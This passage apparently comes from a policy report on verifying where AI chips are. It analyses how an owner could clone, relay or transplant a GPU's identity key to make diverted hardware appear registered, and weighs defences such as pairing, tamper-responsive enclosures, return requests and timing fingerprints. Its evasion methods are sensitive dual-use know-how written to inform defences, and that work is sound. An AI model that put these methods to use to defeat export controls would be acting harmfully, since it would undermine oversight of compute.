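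Researchers have taken keys other than identity keys from GPUs. In *GPUBreach* (2026), a malicious program recovered another application's temporary private keys while they were briefly in the memory of the desktop or workstation GPU that both programs were using. This is a reason to keep identity keys out of general GPU memory, as Nvidia's design already does.

An attacker might instead look for a flaw in the GPU's security firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that leading AI chips such as Nvidia's have no dedicated hardware security module, a component built only to store and use keys. Nvidia's GPUs have a processor with broader duties, which means more software that could contain a mistake. According to the report, on-chip checks will probably have irreparable design flaws without a major effort to prevent them.

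The remaining physical option is to open the chip. Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser-scanning microscopes as instruments that could reveal a stored key, but they don't report that anyone has used either on an Nvidia GPU's key. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that the equipment to reverse-engineer a cryptographic chip costs $500,000 to $2 million, or that a laboratory can be rented for $5,000 to $10,000 a day, though it also describes the barrier as $50,000 or more. The paper is about stealing an AI model built into a chip, and none of its figures is for reading an identity key from a leading-edge GPU and leaving the GPU in working order.

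Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to probe thousands of chips one at a time. Laboratory rents suggest that time might be a bigger obstacle than money. If a laboratory could process one GPU a day without breaking any, which is a generous assumption for the attacker, copying 1,000 keys would cost $5 million to $10 million in rent. The GPUs themselves would be worth about $30 million, at the $30,000 each that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses. But the work would take 1,000 days, which is nearly all of the roughly three-year useful life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI accelerator. Several laboratories would be faster, and these estimates would not apply to a method that needed no laboratory. The cost of the CPU attack fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, which is a reason to distrust any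 untested estimate.

Keys can also leak before a chip is sold. Sakurai notes that a CPU manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret from which the CPU derives it. The Ritual engineer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every CPU they ship and that a government could compel them to hand some over, though the engineer labels this as speculation. If an accelerator manufacturer kept similar records, one leak could give an attacker thousands of keys without the need to open any chips. A manufacturer can avoid keeping such records if each chip generates its own key and releases only the public half. Ansari considers supply chain compromise the more serious threat from states because it can affect a whole production run.

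### Making the key harder to copy

**Non-exportable keys** are the standard precaution. The chip has a command to sign a number but none to release the key, so ordinary software can't copy it. This doesn't stop someone who can observe the hardware while it signs. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key, which was also inside a protected area that ordinary software could not read, by observing that area in operation. Ansari warns that commercially available tools can sometimes recover keys from small cryptographic circuits by measuring their power use or electromagnetic emissions. Designers can add protection against such measurements, but it takes some extra chip area and design effort.

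**Keys derived from the silicon** don't need to be stored. Chips differ slightly from one another, for example in which memory cells tend to settle at 0 and which at 1 when the power comes on. A circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) uses such differences to produce the same key each time the chip starts. An attacker who opens an unpowered chip will find no key in its fuses.

The term "physically unclonable function" (PUF) overstates the protection, however, because only the silicon is unclonable. The key derived from it is an ordinary number, which is present in the chip's circuits while the chip is running. If an attacker recovers the key from those circuits, a copy will work in any decoy. (Comparing measurements of the chip directly, without reducing them to a key, has different weaknesses.) O'Gara and colleagues add that memory-based PUFs do not protect the rest of the chip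 from tampering.

Some researchers are working on signing chips in which any attempt to probe the circuit would tend to disturb the variations that produce the key. The Ritual engineer's essay describes one such project as a four-year programme. The engineer originally used stronger wording about these chips, but revised it after a reader objected to "physically impossible".

### When the original and the copy both answer

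If an identity key can be copied, the verifier needs a way to detect the copy. Ansari lists inconsistencies in a chip registry among the signs that could expose tampering by a state. A duplicate key can produce a very clear inconsistency, but only if both devices that hold it respond to the verifier.

In the GPU 17 example, the chip is registered in Tokyo but works in Shanghai, and a decoy in Tokyo holds a copy of its key. Suppose a landmark in Tokyo receives a valid answer from GPU 17 within 1 millisecond, and five minutes later a landmark close to Shanghai also receives one within 1 millisecond. No chip can travel the 1,760 kilometres between them in five minutes, and if only one device held the key, relaying would have made one of the answers late. Two devices must therefore have the key. The verifier would not know which was the original, but it would have strong grounds for an inspection.

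Now suppose the owner blocks the GPU in Shanghai from contacting any verifier. The registry then contains only answers from Tokyo, which arrive at the right speed and with the right signature, just as they would if the key had never been copied.

The chance of discovery therefore depends on how often the original makes a mistake:

```
chance of a conflict within n days = 1 - (1 - q)^n

q = chance per day that the hidden original answers a verifier

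q = 1%:  63% within 100 days
q = 0:    0% for ever
```

The calculation assumes that the decoy answers every day. Challenging the decoy every minute instead would not help, since that does not change *q*.

Moving many chips may not make secrecy much harder, because their chances of answering by mistake are unlikely to be independent. One firewall can cut off a whole data centre, and if the owner sets it up correctly, *q* falls to nearly zero for every GPU there at once. If the chances were independent, an owner who had moved 1,000 GPUs, each with a 0.1% chance per day of answering by mistake, would face a 63% chance of at least one conflict on the first day.

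To avoid detection, the owner has to keep his GPUs out of Nvidia's online attestation, so he would struggle to rent them to customers who insist on verified confidential computing. If Nvidia compared its attestation records with the registry, a single customer check in Shanghai could expose the copy. An owner who is training his own models doesn't need such customers and loses little by staying offline.

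Requiring each chip to renew a licence to keep working would not force a conflict either. If the verifier issued GPU 17's licence based on the decoy's answers, the owner could forward it to the real GPU 17, and the verifier would still have dealt with only one device.

### Why methods for catching counterfeits do less here

Most experience with copied chip identities comes from counterfeiting, where the buyer is the victim. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) cites a 2012 US Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry that found more than 1,800 suspected counterfeits in American military equipment, including some in the mission computers of fighter jets. As the buyer, the military had every reason to help find them.

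Duplicate detection works well when buyers cooperate. If a counterfeiter copies one genuine chip's identity into 500 fakes, the buyers will register them, and the manufacturer will find 500 entries for the same chip. The counterfeiter cannot prevent this because he no longer controls the fakes.

A chip owner who copies his own key controls both devices, so he can register one, hide the other and report nothing. The blocklist for stolen mobile phones, which IAPS offers as a familiar example of remote checking, similarly depends on honest owners, because a network can refuse a stolen phone by its identity number only after someone has reported the theft.

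Duplicate detection works best against an outsider who copies the key of an honest owner's GPU, because the honest GPU would continue to respond. But a smuggler gains little from such a copy when the verifier expects particular chips. The honest owner's GPU is already where it should be, and the smuggler can't use its key to account for a different GPU that is missing. Duplicate detection is still worth having because it takes little to run and can expose mistakes.

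### Keys and counters that change

A counter is a simple way to make duplicates more visible. The chip includes a number in each signed answer and adds one each time, while the registry remembers the last number it accepted. A stronger version replaces the key itself after every answer:

```
next key = H(current key)

H = a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse
```

Suppose someone copies a chip after its 41st answer. If the copy gives answer 42 and the original then also tries to give answer 42, the verifier knows that two devices are using the same identity, even if both answer from the same place.

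If the owner keeps the original from answering, the registry accepts answers 42, 43 and 44 from the decoy while the original stays at 41. An inspector who later powered on the original would get answer 42 when the registry expected 45. A fixed key would not leave this evidence, but the owner still has the original and can erase the mismatch by running it through the challenges it missed.

Keys that change with the firmware have a similar strength and weakness. Sakurai notes that the attestation keys of server CPUs change with every security update, much as the H100's changes with its firmware. A thief who had the machine for one afternoon would lose access at the next update, but the owner can copy the new key by repeating the CPU attack, which would take about another 15 minutes.

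Frequent updates would be a serious obstacle only if each extraction were slow or risked damaging the chip. If one extraction in ten destroyed the GPU, about a third would be lost after four updates. This assumes the owner can extract only the temporary attestation key, not the fused secrets behind it.

A new identity is useful when hardware passes to a new owner. The Ritual engineer explains that a factory reset gives an Intel server a new platform identity, and that endorsements of the old one then no longer count. An honest buyer can therefore reset the server so that any keys a previous owner copied become useless. A GPU with a permanently fused key would need another method, such as spare keys. A registry would also have to decide when to accept a new identity, since a dishonest owner could request one too.

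### Cancelling a copied key

Revoking a key means adding its certificate to a public list of certificates that verifiers should reject. This is most useful where one stolen key works everywhere, because a single entry disables every decoy that uses it. Sakurai recommends that organisations keep their own lists, since it may take longer to report a compromised machine and wait for the manufacturer to act.

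For a registered chip, revocation ends the false reports from Tokyo. It does not bring the GPU back from Shanghai, and it does not stop the GPU from working unless the chip also has some kind of remote lock. The verifier also has to learn of the copy before it can revoke anything, and it can't if the original stays silent.

Revocation becomes very expensive if a flaw exposes the keys of an entire chip model. Revoking them all would leave both smugglers and honest owners without valid keys. Issuing new keys would not help if the flaw were permanent, as it is in Intel's current CPUs, because an owner could copy the new keys the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

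### Asking for the chip itself

Even if copying a key goes unnoticed, the verifier can demand the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which officials choose chips from the registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A decoy device holding copied keys would not satisfy the request, because the owner has to hand over a GPU.

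A small number of requests can expose large-scale diversion. If an owner has moved 100 of his 1,000 GPUs, 20 random requests have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The burden on honest owners should be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. Data centres therefore already have procedures for removing GPUs, and officials could lend a spare while they examined the original.

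An owner with good connections might still fly a GPU back from Shanghai before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use established couriers, to make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country. A replica containing the copied key could pass both a serial number check and a signature request, so the staff who receive the chip would also need to run a demanding calculation on it and confirm that it performs like the model in the registry.

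## Can the key holder be moved away from the compute?

An owner can move the key holder if the compute will run without it or with a replacement. Transplanting needs neither a stolen secret nor a fast link, so it passes both the signature and timing checks. A search for duplicate keys also finds nothing, because only one copy of the key exists.

The owner still has to get the GPU running in Shanghai without the part he left behind. If that part was a TPM, he can plug the GPU into another server. If the GPU needs a security chip on its own board to start but accepts any genuine chip of that type, a spare from a broken board might be enough. A defence therefore has to tie the compute to one particular key holder.

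### A TPM on a SIM card

Phones have little room for a separate TPM chip. *simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019) instead puts the TPM on the SIM card, the removable card that identifies a phone to its network.

A TPM keeps a record of the software a device loads as it starts, and later signs that record. It can't inspect the device, so it records whatever measurements the device sends. On a PC this is usually safe, because the manufacturer solders the TPM to the motherboard and only a sophisticated hardware attack can separate them. A SIM card is removable, so someone could put it in a device running malicious software and send it the measurements of an uncompromised phone, which the card would sign.

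The usual defense against Parno's cuckoo attack is to know in advance which TPM should reply. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this defense depends on the TPM staying fixed to its motherboard. They found the same weakness in an older server design that ran TPMs on a removable plug-in card.

They proposed two ways to restore the tie. One is an encrypted channel between the card and the phone. The phone's trusted execution environment has a key certified by the phone's maker, and the card executes only commands that arrive over a channel set up with that key. The card can accept only one particular phone or any genuine one. Accepting any genuine phone may suit a user who changes phones, but a similar rule for AI servers would let an owner attach a transplanted key holder to any cheap server of an approved type.

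The other proposal is distance bounding, in which the card checks that the phone is nearby. The card sends a random number and times the phone's signed reply. In 30 trials, the phone took between 563 and 894 microseconds. Chakraborty and colleagues considered a limit of 721 microseconds, which the phone met 83% of the time. If the card required only 14 of 30 replies to arrive within that limit, a phone that really was nearby would almost never fail.

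However, a phone that replied in 563 microseconds would have 158 microseconds to spare, which an attacker could use for a relay. The paper estimated that a link of about 49 megabits per second would already give the attacker a 0.1% chance of success, and concluded that such attacks are feasible.

The same result would be fairly good for a chip tracker. A signal in fibre can cover a detour of at most 16 kilometres in 158 microseconds, so a key holder with that limit would stop signing long before its GPU reached Shanghai. The clock is the harder problem. A SIM card gets its clock signal from the phone, and Chakraborty and colleagues had to consider an attacker who pauses it. A transplanted key holder would get its power and perhaps its clock signal from the owner's decoy, so it would need its own clock, one that the owner can't slow down.

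### Stickers in place of servers

The Super Micro case involved a simpler separation, between a server and its label. The indictment, summarised in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

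According to the indictment, the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the company was supposedly storing the real ones. The manufacturer audited the site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that some of the replicas later stood in for servers that the US Commerce Department came to inspect. They say surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing for that visit by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

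The U.S. Department of Justice states that these are all allegations. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those counts but does not prove the case against the other two.

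Nothing in the press release suggests that anyone moved or copied a cryptographic key. A non-working replica cannot sign a challenge, so even a basic cryptographic check should have exposed these replicas. But if that check had relied on a TPM, someone running a similar scheme could have kept a working motherboard for each server and still shipped the GPUs. That would cost more than a sticker, but probably far less than the GPUs.

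### Putting the key in the compute die

Putting the key in the compute die makes transplanting impractical. Some GPUs, like the H100, already have a key there, so the tracker only has to use it.

New tracking circuits would take much longer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that it might take one to four years to change all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips no longer mattered for frontier AI. If manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, the change would be complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Another advantage of integration is that nobody can divert chips before the manufacturer adds the security circuit, because the circuit is part of the chip's die.

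Cloning remains possible with a die-level key, though riskier for the owner, and relaying is no harder.

### Making each part depend on the other

Where the key holder has to be a separate part, designers can pair it with the compute cryptographically. The key holder could refuse to sign unless its compute is present, much as the SIM card refuses commands from the wrong phone. The verifier would then notice a missing answer. Or the compute could refuse to run without its key holder, which would leave the owner with a useless GPU in Shanghai. The check between the two parts is a small challenge-response exchange:

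```
compute    -> key holder:  a fresh random number
key holder -> compute:     the same number, signed
compute:                   runs for a limited time if the signature matches
                           the public key fixed in it at the factory
```

Pairing fails if the owner can lengthen the connection between the parts. A GPU in Shanghai could send its random number over the internet to the key holder in Tokyo and receive a valid signature in return. Rajaraman and colleagues put the radio, the cryptographic circuit and the GPU in one package because any other arrangement would leave a link that an attacker could lengthen. If the parts must be farther apart, the pairing check needs its own strict time limit.

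The parts also have to keep checking for each other. If the key holder checks for its compute only at startup, the owner could start it in Tokyo, leave it on and then ship the GPU to Shanghai. If the key holder needs a new response from the compute for every challenge, a GPU in Shanghai would add about 18 milliseconds to each answer. A landmark could detect that delay the same way it would detect a relay, but it would have the same difficulty near borders.

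The 5G CATS design goes further by making the compute depend on the location check. Each time the GPU passes, the verifier sends it a lease, a signed permission to run that soon expires. A circuit called an interlock stops the GPU when the lease runs out, so cutting off the radio also stops the compute. An earlier design, PowerCATS, erased the key after a failed check, which left the chip unable to start. Rajaraman and colleagues rejected this because they expect compliant chips to fail about one check in 1,000. They would instead flag a chip that fails nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, a compliant chip should do so in only about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks. The cellular timing has been tested only in simulation, and the design assumes that the package resists tampering.

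An owner might try to disable the circuit that enforces a lease or a pairing check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through the chip, each responsible for a simple but essential operation. Each circuit generates its own random number and stops working unless it receives a recent licence for that number. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. But the scheme doesn't establish where the chip is, because the licences would probably reach it through its owner, who could forward them to Shanghai.

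Pairing can also tie GPUs to one another. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", in which each chip can connect only to other chips in its own group. An owner who removed three GPUs from a server could not add them to a larger cluster in Shanghai, but might still be able to use them separately.

Repairs complicate all these schemes because each replacement chip needs a new pairing, and an owner could try to pass off a transplant as a repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, at which a site with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 annually. In simTPM, the user, the mobile carrier or an employer can approve a new phone for data that was tied to the old one, but a chip registry couldn't leave that decision to the owner. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement within a fixed set as an open research question.

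Pairing does not prevent cloning, because the owner can keep the original pair together in Shanghai while a copy of the key answers challenges in Tokyo. It doesn't prevent relaying either, since an intact pair will sign challenges forwarded to it.

### Challenges that need the full compute

A verifier can also ask for work that a small decoy cannot do. It sends the device a random number, and the device generates two large matrices from it. The device multiplies them and returns a short digest of the result, and the key holder then signs a record of the exchange. If the calculation uses whole numbers, every correct device gets exactly the same digest, so the verifier can compute it beforehand on its own GPU.

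Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the processor in a decoy performs 10¹². A task of 10¹³ operations would take the following times, leaving out ordinary network and server delays:

| Where the work happens | Calculation | Extra travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU at the declared site | 10 ms | 0 ms | 10 ms |
| GPU in Shanghai, decoy in Tokyo | 10 ms | 18 ms | 28 ms |
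| GPU in Kaliningrad, decoy in Gdansk | 10 ms | 1 ms | 11 ms |
| The decoy's own processor | 10,000 ms | 0 ms | 10,000 ms |

With a limit of 20 milliseconds, the decoy fails if it does the calculation itself or sends it to Shanghai, but passes if it sends it to Kaliningrad. Longer tasks would make relaying harder to detect. If the task took a full second, normal variation in the GPU's speed could hide the trip to Shanghai too.

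A single GPU in Tokyo could also help many decoys. If each key holder received one 10-millisecond task an hour, and no two tasks overlapped, one GPU could in principle do the work for 360,000 of them. The verifier should therefore challenge every registered chip at a site at the same moment. This would briefly interrupt the owner's work.

Even simultaneous tasks measure only how much compute is at the site. An owner could keep older or unrestricted GPUs in Tokyo and run the tasks on them instead of on the registered ones, if they were fast enough. To rule this out, the verifier needs something that identifies the individual GPU, such as a fingerprint.

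Work-based challenges help against cloning and transplanting because neither decoy has a GPU behind it. They help against relaying only to the extent that the time limit does.

### Sealing the parts together

An enclosure can protect a key holder and its compute even if nothing inside ties them together. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident measures, which let an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with the hardware, from tamper-respondent ones, which react to interference, for example by deleting keys. They use "tamper-resistant" for protection that some attackers cannot afford to defeat, and "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker could.

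The best-developed proposals for AI chips are called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each AI chip and its memory share an enclosure with a second processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through that processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

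The owner's position after opening the enclosure depends on the response:

| Response to opening | Can the key still answer from Tokyo? | Can the GPU run in Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage only | Yes, until someone inspects it | Yes |
| Erases the key | No | Yes |
| Erases the key and disables the GPU | No | No |

Petrie and Aarne consider visible damage sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the enclosures. For remote tracking, erasing the key would work better than visible damage, because the verifier would soon notice that a chip had stopped answering. But the owner would still have a working GPU. Disabling the GPU matters most against a government that no longer cares about being caught.

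O'Gara and colleagues describe three ways to detect an intrusion: a fine electrical mesh around the hardware, sensors that measure the electrical properties of the enclosure, and radio waves whose reflections change if someone opens the enclosure. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering.

AI hardware is much harder to enclose than those modules. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs very fast connections to neighbouring chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and these connections as particular difficulties, because both have to cross the enclosure's boundary.

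False alarms could be expensive if the response is permanent. If 0.1% of enclosures triggered by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 of them annually, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. That is small compared with the $3 billion value of all the site's GPUs, but each loss could also interrupt a training run. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an extra cost of 1–2% (about $300–$600 per GPU) would normally count as a significant burden. They put the threshold at 5% ($1,500) if regulation required the hardware and 20% ($6,000) if leaders strongly supported it.

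Physical destruction of the chip has been tested at least once. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, reports eight tests in a project that used Nvidia's P100, a much older accelerator. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose and three failed or had no clear effect. The project left tamper detection and safety certification for later, so the method is far from ready to install in a data centre.

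An enclosure added to existing hardware would avoid the wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a part such as the network card or BMC with a secure version, but warn that this part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than circuitry built into the accelerator. The enclosure would therefore have to surround both the secure part and the accelerator.

Sealing can also prevent cloning if the enclosure erases the key before anyone can read it. The enclosure can't stop a software flaw from leaking the key through the normal connections, and Scher and Thiergart warn that whoever makes the enclosure or its processor could include a hidden way to extract the key. The FlexHEG designers would make the second processor open source so that all sides could examine it. Detecting relaying would still require a separate location check.

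### Inspecting and recalling the hardware

Inspectors can look for the compute directly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering and test that the equipment works. Inspectors should also check the identity of whoever shows them around, because the Super Micro indictment alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

An inspector who powers on a server and requests a signature would detect an empty replica but might miss a transplant, because a server with a TPM and no GPUs can still produce a valid signature. The inspector needs a signature from each GPU, or at least needs the server to complete a calculation demanding enough to require the right number of GPUs. Testing all the GPUs simultaneously would prevent the owner from presenting the same one several times.

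This kind of visit can also help against cloning and relaying. If the inspector first disconnects the server from the network, a forwarding box cannot reach Shanghai unless it has a hidden radio link. Disconnection alone would not stop a copied key, as Parno noted, but a decoy with a copied key would fail the calculation unless it contained a suitable GPU.

An inspection only establishes where the GPUs are that day, and the owner could remove them the next. Avellar and Grunewald suggest borrowing a system from nuclear verification that uses cameras and laser scanners to monitor a boundary around guarded items. It would show someone carrying GPUs out of a rack between visits. They also note that inspectors who concentrated on known facilities failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspections have a similar limit, since an inspector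 in Tokyo can discover that GPUs are missing but not that they are in Shanghai.

Random return requests can detect transplanting only if the owner has to return the compute itself. If the registry has one TPM key for a whole server, an owner who moved the GPUs elsewhere and left the TPM in Tokyo could satisfy a request for the TPM. Officials could instead request a GPU by its serial number, but a serial number is easy to move to another chip. If each GPU die contains a key, officials can request a particular GPU, power it on, and check its signature and performance together.

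A return request also defeats a relay, because the owner can forward a signature from Shanghai in milliseconds but has to fly a GPU back. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Those countries are only a few hours from China by air, so a deadline shorter than 48 hours would be safer, though honest owners would have less time to take a GPU out of service and ship it.

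## Can a measured fingerprint of the chip replace the key?

In small tests, researchers have told GPUs of the same model apart by measuring them, without using a stored key. But the best-tested method for data-centre GPUs takes about three seconds, long enough to hide the delay from relaying between Shanghai and Tokyo. A fingerprint can therefore make transplanting and cloning much harder while making relaying easier.

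A fingerprint comes from the compute itself, so the owner has no key to copy and no key-holding part to unplug. To send the right answer from Tokyo, he needs to have the GPU there, a good imitation of it, or a connection to it.

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a fingerprint of this kind can belong to the chip rather than to the computer around it. It identified computers through a web browser by timing the units that make up the graphics processor. Swapping the hard drives of two identical PCs did not move their fingerprints, but swapping the CPUs, which contained the graphics processors, moved each fingerprint with its CPU.

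According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), any fingerprint should be unique to its device and stable over time and under interference. A fingerprint used to track chips must also be very quick to measure and impossible for the owner to imitate.

### A race between processor cores

Tee and Happel fingerprint a GPU by recording the order in which its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each a group of processor cores, update a shared counter. An Nvidia H200 has 132 SMs. In every round, one thread on each SM waits for a short delay, then reads the counter and adds one to it, so the number it reads shows its place in the order. The order differs from one GPU to another, and the numbers recorded over many rounds form the fingerprint.

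The verifier's seed determines which thread takes part on each SM and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Tee and Happel adapted the race from work by Hohentanner and colleagues on identifying GPUs through web browsers. They refined it by trial and error, without understanding the chip's internals in detail, so it is hard to predict how a fingerprint will change as the chip ages or how difficult it would be to imitate.

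The program ran on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace, ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs in all. The distance between two fingerprints was the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of runs raised the figure to 100% (98.5% to 100%). A separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

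These are good results for a simple comparison that uses no machine learning, but 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs. Suppose one pair in 500 were similar enough to confuse the verifier. A test of 276 pairs would then have about a 57% chance of including no such pair. In a fleet of 1,000 GPUs, though, each would have about two lookalikes, and a GPU left in Tokyo might be used to pass the checks for two that had been moved to Shanghai. The verifier could guard against this by challenging every GPU at once, since each run occupies the whole chip. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of GPUs will require more fingerprints, both at registration and at each check.

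Tee and Happel's test also differs from what a tracker would do. It measured how often the closest match was correct, but a tracker already knows which GPU should answer. It would compare the answer with that GPU's record and decide whether the match is close enough. Because runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, a strict threshold would reject some genuine GPUs, and loosening it would accept more GPUs with similar fingerprints. The test does not establish how often either error would occur.

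### A map of delays inside the chip

Alpay and Alpay use a different fingerprint. Their program times how long each SM takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. The SMs take turns so that they don't interfere with one another. The resulting table of delays, or latency map, reflects both the chip's layout and its manufacturing differences.

To test whether the map stays the same, an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, was run at full load for six hours while 358 maps were recorded. The delay for each SM typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. Every map correlated with the first at 0.9997 or higher. This is strong evidence that heavy work does not disturb the map over six hours, though it comes from one GPU at a steady temperature of about 62 °C.

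Alpay and Alpay's evidence that the map can tell chips apart is much weaker. A classifier separated two Blackwell dies with 100% accuracy, but they were in different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so a verifier could distinguish them by counting SMs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this result doesn't show the map can separate two GPUs of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that.

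A companion paper, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), did compare two GPUs of the same model. It told the two L40s apart every time, and their latency maps had a correlation of only 0.63. Part of the difference probably comes from which SMs are switched off, because each L40 uses 142 of the 144 on its die. There are only 10,296 ways to choose two SMs out of 144, so this pattern alone could not identify every chip in a fleet of millions. The remaining differences would have to come from manufacturing variation, and one pair of GPUs can't show how much of that there is.

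Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model, not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses small differences in how GPUs round the results of arithmetic. All GPUs of one type round the same way, so such a test could detect an H100 replaced by a cheaper chip, but not by another H100.

### Did the network test locate the GPU?

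Alpay and Alpay combined the map with a location test. For a rented B200, timings from 168 internet probes placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations tested. For a V100 in a region with fewer probes, the timings placed the machine within 270 kilometres and also ruled out all eleven.

Like their other network timings, these locate the host computer's connection, not the GPU. The researchers put the network evidence and the latency map into one certificate, protected by hashes, which are short digests that change if anyone alters the contents. The hashes can't show that both measurements came from the same machine.

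The map is supposed to expose a stand-in, but it does not depend on a fresh challenge from the verifier, so a stand-in would not have to contact the GPU for each check. The owner could save one map and keep submitting it after the GPU had broken down. A saved map would then work as well as a copied key, so the scheme would no longer resist cloning.

This matters less for customers renting GPUs in the cloud, whom Alpay and Alpay had in mind, because a customer runs the measuring program herself and the provider would have to interfere with it to deceive her. In chip tracking, the suspect owns the machine and runs the program. The B200 may well have been in the same building as its host, but the 44-kilometre result would have looked the same if it had been elsewhere.

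### Three seconds can hide a relay

Tee and Happel's race uses a fresh challenge, so the owner has to query the real GPU each time unless he can imitate it. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds. As with a slow signature, each millisecond of uncertainty in that time can hide 100 kilometres of distance, so a 1% variation, or 29 milliseconds, would hide a relay of 2,900 kilometres.

The 1% is an illustration, since Tee and Happel do not report how much the run time varies. Shanghai is 1,760 kilometres from Tokyo, and relaying the challenge there adds about 18 milliseconds, or 0.6% of the run. The detour between Gdansk and Kaliningrad adds about 0.03%.

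An owner might also make the program run faster, by rewriting it or by raising the chip's clock speed. Saving 7%, or about 200 milliseconds, would let the GPU answer on time from the other side of the world. Raising the clock speed might change the order of the race and spoil the fingerprint, but that needs testing. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) argues that the time a dedicated circuit takes to produce the fingerprint is a physical limit. A program on a GPU offers less assurance, because the verifier can't be sure that no faster version exists.

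Ordinary work makes the timing less predictable too. When Monfared and colleagues timed calculations on T4 and H100 GPUs, the calculations took longer if a language model was running at the same time, and larger models caused longer delays. A verifier could tell owners to stop other work during a check. If it allowed extra time for busy GPUs instead, an owner in Shanghai could pause his own work and use the extra time for the relay.

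So a tracker that replaces a key in the compute die with this fingerprint is better protected against cloning but worse against relaying. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the chip's owner can do. An owner who can't extract a key but can rent a fast connection would prefer to face the fingerprint check.

### Shorter runs and separate exchanges

The obvious remedy is a shorter run, and some evidence suggests it could work. The accuracy of Laor and colleagues' browser method levelled off after about two seconds of measurement. They also built a prototype that recorded the order in which parts of the GPU got access to a shared resource. It identified its computer 98% of the time in only 150 milliseconds. But they tested it on a small group of desktop PCs with Intel graphics, which does not establish that such a short measurement could tell thousands of H200s apart.

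| Length of run | Distance hidden by a 1% variation | Variation needed to hide an 18 ms relay (Shanghai–Tokyo) | Variation needed to hide a 1 ms relay (Kaliningrad–Gdansk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 ms | 2,900 km | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 150 ms | 150 km | 12% | 0.7% |
| 10 ms | 10 km | 180% | 10% |

A verifier could also divide the long run into many short ones. Suppose it sent 290 challenges of 10 milliseconds each, and released each seed only after receiving the previous answer. The GPU would do the same amount of work, but a relay from Shanghai would add 18 milliseconds to every challenge, or 5.2 seconds in total. A 1% variation in the time the work takes would still be only 29 milliseconds. This would work only if the short runs together revealed as much about the chip as one long run does, and if the host CPU's delay, which would also occur 290 times, were predictable.

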